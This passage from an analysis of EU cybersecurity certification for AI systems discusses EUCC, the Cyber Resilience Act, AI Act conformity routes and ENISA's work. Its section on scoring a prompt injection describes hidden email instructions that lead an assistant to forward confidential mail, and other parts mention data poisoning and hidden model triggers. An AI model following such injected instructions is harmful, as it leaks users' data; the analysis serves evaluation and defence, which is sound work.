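|---|---|---|
| A product receives an EUCC certificate | CSA and the EUCC regulation | In operation since February 2025 |
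| The certificate creates a presumption of conformity with the CRA | CRA, Article 27(8) and (9) | The power exists, but the Commission had not drafted the necessary act by June 2026 |
| Compliance with the CRA satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement | CRA, Article 12(1); AI Act, Article 42(3) | In law, though the main duties under both Acts apply later |

The middle step is the weakest because the presumption may require a further legal act. Article 27(8), quoted in the compliance firm Prighter's *Conformity of the product with digital elements*, grants the presumption to products certified under any CSA scheme, again only "in so far as" the certificate covers the CRA's requirements. Read literally, the presumption could apply automatically. But Article 27(9) empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and ENISA considers in *Cyber Resilience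 Act implementation via EUCC and its applicable technical elements* (2025) that the presumption requires such an act.

The act could be valuable to manufacturers because, according to Prighter's *Recital 82*, it may also specify how an EUCC certificate replaces the third-party assessment that the CRA would otherwise require. The recital's examples are microprocessors and hardware security modules (devices that store cryptographic keys). The EUCC already covers these kinds of product, so the Commission is probably not designing this link with AI systems in mind.

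In June 2026, officials were still refining the conditions for the presumption, according to the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026). They planned to circulate a paper on the act's content that month and a draft later. Participants asked what would happen to a product if its EUCC certificate were withdrawn, but the minutes record no answer. The question would matter for AI too, because a system that relied on the whole chain could lose its presumption under both laws at once.

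ENISA's study, published in February 2025, compares the EUCC with the CRA and proposes technical additions that would let one evaluation cover the requirements of both, partly by updating protection profiles. ENISA calls the work exploratory and does not present it as guidance. It asked manufacturers and assessment bodies to run pilots and send in their experience, but the study's page includes no results. The page therefore doesn't show how much extra work a certified product would need to satisfy the CRA, let alone the AI Act.

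Even a completed chain would have limits, because each step passes on only what the previous one covered. If a security target covers only encryption and logins, it can support a presumption only about those, even when it passes through the CRA. The provider would have to address AI-specific attacks, such as poisoned training data, separately before its declaration could cover them.

### How harmonised standards compare

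Most providers will probably look first to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and whose references it has published in the Official Journal. A system that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A certificate gives the same legal benefit, but a provider can apply a standard itself. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the AI Act also lets providers assess their own compliance. Once a suitable standard exists, a provider that wants only the legal presumption has little reason to pay what a Common Criteria evaluation costs.

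The relevant standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is still a draft. It is usually called prEN 18282 and comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards organisations. It supports Article 15(5) and requires providers to identify the vulnerabilities and threats relevant to their system, choose measures against each attack that the Act names, and test those measures. The tests include attempts to poison the system, adversarial inputs and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

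The draft standard, prEN 18282, covers only threats specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. EUCC evaluations have so far covered nearly the opposite, with well-developed methods for chips, encryption and access control. A certificate could therefore complement the standard. The ranking program's provider might use prEN 18282 for data poisoning and a certificate for the security of the underlying software. The draft also adopts the AI Act's definition of cybersecurity, which concerns malicious third parties, and so avoids the clash with the CSA's broader definition.

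The AI Act standards, which the Commission originally wanted by 30 April 2025, have also been delayed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) exceptionally allowed a standard to skip the final vote if national members supported it at the enquiry stage, with any comments held over for the next version. The public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards institute. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists the standard as still under development.

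One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is finished. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that it was approved in June and that the Commission was expected to publish its reference later in the year. The CRA's standards are at a similar stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first, which sets general principles, came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 others are in preparation. All three routes are therefore incomplete, but the standards route has a draft written specifically for Article 15(5), and the certificate route has nothing comparable.

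### General-purpose models fall outside Article 42

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The relevant threats include model theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures.

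No certificate creates a presumption of conformity with Article 55, because both cybersecurity routes in Article 42 refer only to high-risk AI systems and to Article 15. When a general-purpose model is part of a high-risk system, both sets of rules apply, as Nolte and colleagues note. If the ranking program used such a model, a certificate for the program could help its provider with Article 15 but would not help the model's developer with Article 55. Developers can rely on a code of practice instead, but recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that codes create no presumption of conformity either.

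This gap is a little odd, because protecting a model's files from theft depends heavily on access control, encryption and secure hardware, which security laboratories understand better than data poisoning.

### Did the legislators coordinate the two Acts?

Casarosa (2022), in *Cybersecurity certification of Artificial Intelligence*, called the AI Act proposal a missed opportunity to connect AI regulation with the Cybersecurity Act (CSA). The proposal hinted at mutual recognition of certificates, but Casarosa argued that the two laws' different approaches to certification could undermine certificates as a source of trust and transparency. The laws differed, for example, in who could participate. ENISA's working group on the cloud scheme included 20 industry representatives and 12 from member states and accreditation bodies, while the proposed European AI board had only national regulators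 as members and would invite outside experts when needed.

Little in the final AI Act addresses this criticism. The 2021 proposal already contained the presumption in Article 42(2) in almost the same words, including the condition about the Official Journal. Recital 122 usefully clarifies that the presumption does not cover robustness or accuracy, but nothing in the Act requires anyone to create a scheme that covers Article 15 or to publish a reference to one. The conflicting definitions of cybersecurity also remain.

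The 2026 amendment deals with a different relationship, between the AI Act and the CRA. A provider reading only the AI Act can now see that the CRA route exists, which is a small improvement. The European Commission's planned guidance on the two laws may help more, since it is meant to cover security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. In June 2026 the Commission was aiming to adopt it by the end of the year. Casarosa's objection about the CSA itself still largely stands. The Commission could answer it most simply by publishing a scheme's reference with a list of the parts of Article 15(5) that its certificates can cover, but that would first require a scheme that covers some of the AI-specific parts.

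## Extending the schemes to AI systems

ENISA has studied whether it could extend the existing schemes to cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. In January 2025 it described the results as encouraging, but it does not appear to have published the full study, and nobody appears to have started work on a scheme.

### ENISA's feasibility study

The study followed *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), which ENISA published in March 2023. That report argued that AI is essentially software, so general standards for information security and quality management can reduce many of its risks if someone explains how to apply them. It found gaps where machine learning differs from other software, mainly in metrics, testing procedures and methods for tracing data from its source to the finished model. It also noted that nobody had officially requested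 an AI certification scheme, and that it was unclear whether the levels "basic", "substantial" and "high" would work for AI.

In *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, its April 2023 announcement of that report, ENISA said it was examining whether an AI scheme was needed and feasible. It formed a group with members from its existing working groups, including those on the Common Criteria, cloud and 5G schemes. The Commission, member states and European standards organisations also took part.

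*European Approach to AI Cybersecurity*, an ENISA presentation from February 2024, describes a study that started from specific uses of AI. For each use, ENISA asked which laws applied, what they required for cybersecurity and which certification scheme might help. It then assessed the risks by listing what an attacker might target, such as the training data or the model, and estimating each attack's likelihood, its consequences and the attack potential it would require. ENISA took most of this procedure from its own method for assessing whole industries and added AI threats from a draft international standard.

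*AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025), a presentation by an ENISA expert, gave the preliminary results. The main proposal was to extend the EUCC and the draft EUCS cloud scheme to cover some AI-specific security controls. For the EUCC, this would mean writing "extended components", which are requirements that the Common Criteria catalogue lacks. One might require a product to verify where its training data came from, and another might require evaluators to try to poison that data. Protection profiles could then combine such requirements for one type of AI product. For the EUCS, "extension profiles" would add AI requirements to the general ones for cloud services.

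Pascu also proposed ways to combine certificates, so that an AI product with an EUCC certificate could run on a cloud service with an EUCS certificate. Other prerequisites were evaluation standards for machine learning, standards for how organisations handle AI threats, and guidance on assessing the risks of particular systems.

This list includes most of what a laboratory would need to evaluate an AI system, so the schemes seem able to accommodate AI requirements. People would still have to write those requirements and agree on how to test them.

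Pascu promised the full report and a public consultation for the first quarter of 2025, but the report does not appear to have been published as of December 2026. The Commission does not appear to have requested an AI scheme either, though the evidence is indirect. *ENISA Perspective on European Standardisation and Certification* (Malatras, October 2025) lists work on Common Criteria, cloud, 5G, digital identity wallets and managed security services, with cryptography as the only other topic under investigation. The management board's assessment in ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) covers the year's certification work but does not mention an AI scheme. A formal request would probably have appeared in one of these sources.

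### The osteoporosis detector

One of ENISA's cases illustrates what extending the schemes might achieve. A private clinic buys access to a cloud platform for training machine-learning models. It trains a model on patients' X-rays, age, gender and body mass, builds a tool that detects osteoporosis, and sells the tool to other clinics.

ENISA names the EUCS as the certification option. The table below works through what a cloud certificate with AI extensions could plausibly cover.

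| Part of the system | What a certificate could cover | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Encryption, security updates and separation between customers | Flaws in the clinic's own software |
| Access control | Who can upload X-rays or change the model | An authorised employee who uploads false records |
| Training data | Whether anyone altered the data after upload | Wrong or poisoned labels in the data before upload |
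| Model storage | Protection against theft or replacement of the model file | Someone who uses the tool's answers to infer patients' data |
| Tool in use | Little, if the tool runs at other clinics | An X-ray that someone has altered to hide the disease |

The certificate would deal with real risks, such as an intruder who can replace the model file and so doesn't need a clever attack on the model. But most entries in the last column are the AI-specific attacks that Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists.

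The legal benefit would be smaller still. The clinic's tool in ENISA's example could be a medical device that needs third-party assessment, which would also make it a high-risk AI system. The platform in principle falls outside the AI Act. Even if the EU adopted the EUCS, the platform certificate that ENISA suggests would not give the clinic a presumption of conformity, because Article 42(2) requires a certificate for the high-risk system itself. The clinic could not use the Cyber Resilience Act route either, because that law excludes medical devices.

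The clinic could instead seek an EUCC certificate for the tool. With a suitable protection profile, the security target would name threats such as altered X-rays, and a laboratory would have to decide whether the model resists them. This would fit the AI Act much better, but the evaluation method is difficult to apply here.

### When the model changes

A clinic that sells an AI tool for reading X-rays will probably want to retrain the model as it collects more images or as customers buy new scanners. An EUCC certificate covers one exact version of a product, and retraining can change the tool's answer for any patient even if the code stays the same. A certification body would struggle to classify retraining as a minor change, so each retraining could require a re-evaluation.

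Systems that learn continuously from the data they encounter in use are harder for a scheme to handle. Bezombes and colleagues warn that attackers can easily poison such a system because its operator can hardly check the quality of incoming data in real time. They write that in high-risk uses it would need continuous validation, monitoring and risk assessment, and "continuous certification if needed". In 2023 they considered this possible in theory but still a research problem. They also point out that people disagree about how often a system must retrain to count as learning continuously, so a scheme with special rules for such systems would have to set its own threshold.

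A provider can avoid the problem by freezing the model between evaluations, but the model in use will then be older. A more ambitious option is to certify the retraining procedure, much as an EUCC evaluation can already include a manufacturer's patching process. A laboratory could examine where the clinic gets new X-rays, who approves them and which tests a retrained model must pass before release.

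This is probably the best available answer, but the effects of retraining are harder to explain than those of a patch. A programmer who fixes a login function can usually explain what changed and why the rest of the product still works. After retraining, the clinic has little evidence except test results, so the certificate would depend heavily on how good the tests are.

### When testing cannot settle the question

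A laboratory can test a login page by entering a wrong password. If the page rejects it, the evaluator can check the code and be fairly sure that the page will reject other wrong passwords. Bezombes and colleagues explain that machine learning is different because models make some errors by design, accept too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, and can produce very different outputs after a small change in the input.

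Suppose the laboratory tries 300 randomly altered X-rays and none of them fools the detector. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar X-rays would do so. But an attacker will look for those X-rays rather than choose at random. Even a low failure rate may give little protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. An attack that works only 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

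Evaluators have some experience with uncertainty, since they use statistics to find traces of a smart card's secret key in noisy measurements of its power consumption. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) cites a white paper by TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, which argues that models are less opaque than people often assume and that experts can analyse their operations in detail. However, the white paper's certification method starts with low-risk uses, which probably exclude a tool that diagnoses patients.

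Standards organisations have also begun to write testing methods. KIOS's *Certification and evaluation*, a list of AI standards, includes a 2024 report by ETSI, a European standards organisation, on security testing for machine learning. The report covers how to generate attacks, how to decide whether a model has passed and when to stop testing, all of which a Common Criteria laboratory would need to know. But it covers only the machine-learning component, not how that component interacts with the rest of the product.

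Different laboratories would also have to reach the same conclusion about the same model. Bezombes and colleagues found that research results on attacks and defences were often not comparable, so it was unclear which defences worked under which conditions. They also found no adequate standards for the skills that AI evaluators need, and warned that unqualified assessors could distort the market with bad assessments.

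### Scoring a prompt injection

Smart cards have their own attack-potential table, but there appears to be no agreed table for attacks on AI models. The general Common Criteria table gives an idea of what would happen without one.

An AI assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies can be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker might tell it to forward confidential emails. The table below scores three such attacks on an assistant that anyone can email or sign up for.

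| Factor | Wording copied from a website | New attack that takes an expert two weeks | New attack that takes an expert three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **8** | **16** |
| Highest step the product can still pass | None | None | AVA_VAN.3 |

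If the copied wording works, the assistant fails at every level, because even an AVA_VAN.1 evaluation includes a search of public sources that would find the attack. Fixing the published attacks would not be enough if an expert could find a new one within two weeks. If the easiest attack took an expert three months, the assistant could reach AVA_VAN.3 and therefore the EUCC's "high" level. But the score would fall to zero once the expert published wording that anyone could copy.

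A provider could avoid this result by leaving the model outside the target of evaluation, or by assuming in the security target that users will check everything the assistant does. Either choice would make the assistant easier to certify without making it harder to attack.

It is better to put the protection outside the model. If ordinary software prevents the assistant from sending any email until the user confirms it, an injection may still fool the model, but the confidential emails won't be sent. A laboratory can test the confirmation step with its existing methods. Bezombes and colleagues recommend the general approach of pairing AI with other hardware or software. In their example, a supervising system switches off a self-driving car when it detects abnormal conditions. They add that the extra components change the security risks of the whole system, so evaluators would still need to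 examine the combination.

Certifying the surrounding components works best when the harm comes from an action that other software can block. It helps less with the osteoporosis detector, where the harm comes from a wrong answer. No simple program can check whether the model has read an X-ray correctly, so a doctor would have to do it.

### Data and models from other suppliers

The clinic depends on the company that runs the platform, on whoever labelled the X-rays and perhaps on the developer of a pre-trained model. Bezombes and colleagues describe tracing data and AI components as a largely unsolved problem that affects most threats. A developer may combine data from many sources and reuse open-source components whose history is unknown.

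The smart-card industry handles a similar dependence through composite evaluation, which works because the chip maker has its own certificate and the obligations that come with it. A developer who publishes a free model online usually has neither. The clinic could state in its security target that the pre-trained model contains no hidden trigger, but evaluators would then assume the absence of one of the attacks they ought to test for.

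Missing documentation makes evaluation harder. Autischer and colleagues tried a sample certification of EmoPy, an open-source system for recognising emotions in faces, which they chose partly because it was small and well documented. They used an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which is not part of any EU scheme and also covers matters such as fairness and transparency. The catalogue gave the evaluation a useful structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. Former developers answered some questions, but the lack of an active development team still limited what the evaluation could establish. This was work in progress on a single abandoned system, so it does not indicate what a commercial evaluation would cost, but it does suggest that laboratories will struggle with open-source components that nobody maintains.

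### Certifying the organisation instead

If an AI system changes too often to certify, an independent body could certify the company that makes it. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, already works this way, and the "cyber posture" certificates in the Commission's CSA2 proposal would too. An organisation's certificate remains valid when the company retrains its model, and could cover how the company selects data, restricts access and responds to attacks.

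The main objection, from Bezombes and colleagues, is that compliance with such standards applies to the organisation and not to a particular system. A well-run clinic can still sell a detector that a small change to an X-ray will fool. The certificate would also have little direct value under the AI Act, because Article 42(2) refers to certified systems and CSA2 links posture certificates mainly to the NIS2 Directive. Pascu lists organisational standards alongside product evaluation, and the standards seem more useful as a supplement to it than as a replacement.

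### Advice from outside the certification framework

ENISA's Advisory Group, which represents outside experts, addressed AI evaluation in June 2025. The Cybersecurity Act bars the group from advising on the certification framework, so it wrote about evaluation methods more generally. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI systems are "not always complete, predictable and repeatable" and concludes that an evaluation process should be "a living system", based on risk and covering a product's operation as well as its design.

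One proposal is for ENISA to publish minimum security standards for different kinds of AI systems, organisations and uses, with metrics and benchmarks for measuring them. A private body could oversee the standards, as Euro NCAP does for car safety tests, and the EU could require an assessment before a system enters the market. The proposal also includes a regulator modelled on EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. It could order changes to an AI system already in use, restrict its sale until the provider fixed a problem, and publish the lessons. Every system would need a named owner whom the regulator could contact.

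The aviation model deals with change better than the EUCC because the regulator keeps its powers after approval and learns from failures across the industry. But it would be much more intrusive than voluntary certification and would need a new legal basis. The proposal for metrics is easier to adopt, but it has the same difficulty as the EUCC, because people must first agree on what to measure. The group's opinion does not bind ENISA.

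### An evaluation body that will not certify

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, is the EU's most recent plan for evaluating AI models and takes a different approach. It promises support for an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. This capacity would assess the most advanced general-purpose models before release, including their ability to help with cyberattacks, and check whether developers' safeguards work. The Commission notes that most of the leading organisations doing such work are outside the EU. It also plans to propose criteria for independent evaluators under the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

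A footnote specifies that the new capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body". Its evaluations will help developers comply, but it will not certify their models. Its evaluators will have more freedom than an EUCC laboratory to change their tests whenever a new model or attack appears, because they will not have to wait for a scheme or a protection profile. However, developers will get neither a certificate that buyers could compare nor a presumption of conformity.

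EUCC laboratories test whether attackers can defeat a product's protections. The new AI evaluators will mainly assess what harm a model could do to others and whether the developer has reduced that risk. The two assessments overlap in testing whether someone can bypass a model's safeguards, but a model that resists theft and tampering very well could still be dangerous when used by a paying customer.

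The European Commission also warns that AI is reducing the expertise, time and resources that attackers need. Expertise and time are two of the five factors in the Common Criteria's scoring table. If an AI model can do in a day what used to take an expert a month, attacks on products that contain no AI, such as routers and smart cards, will also score fewer points, and laboratories may need to reassess those products.
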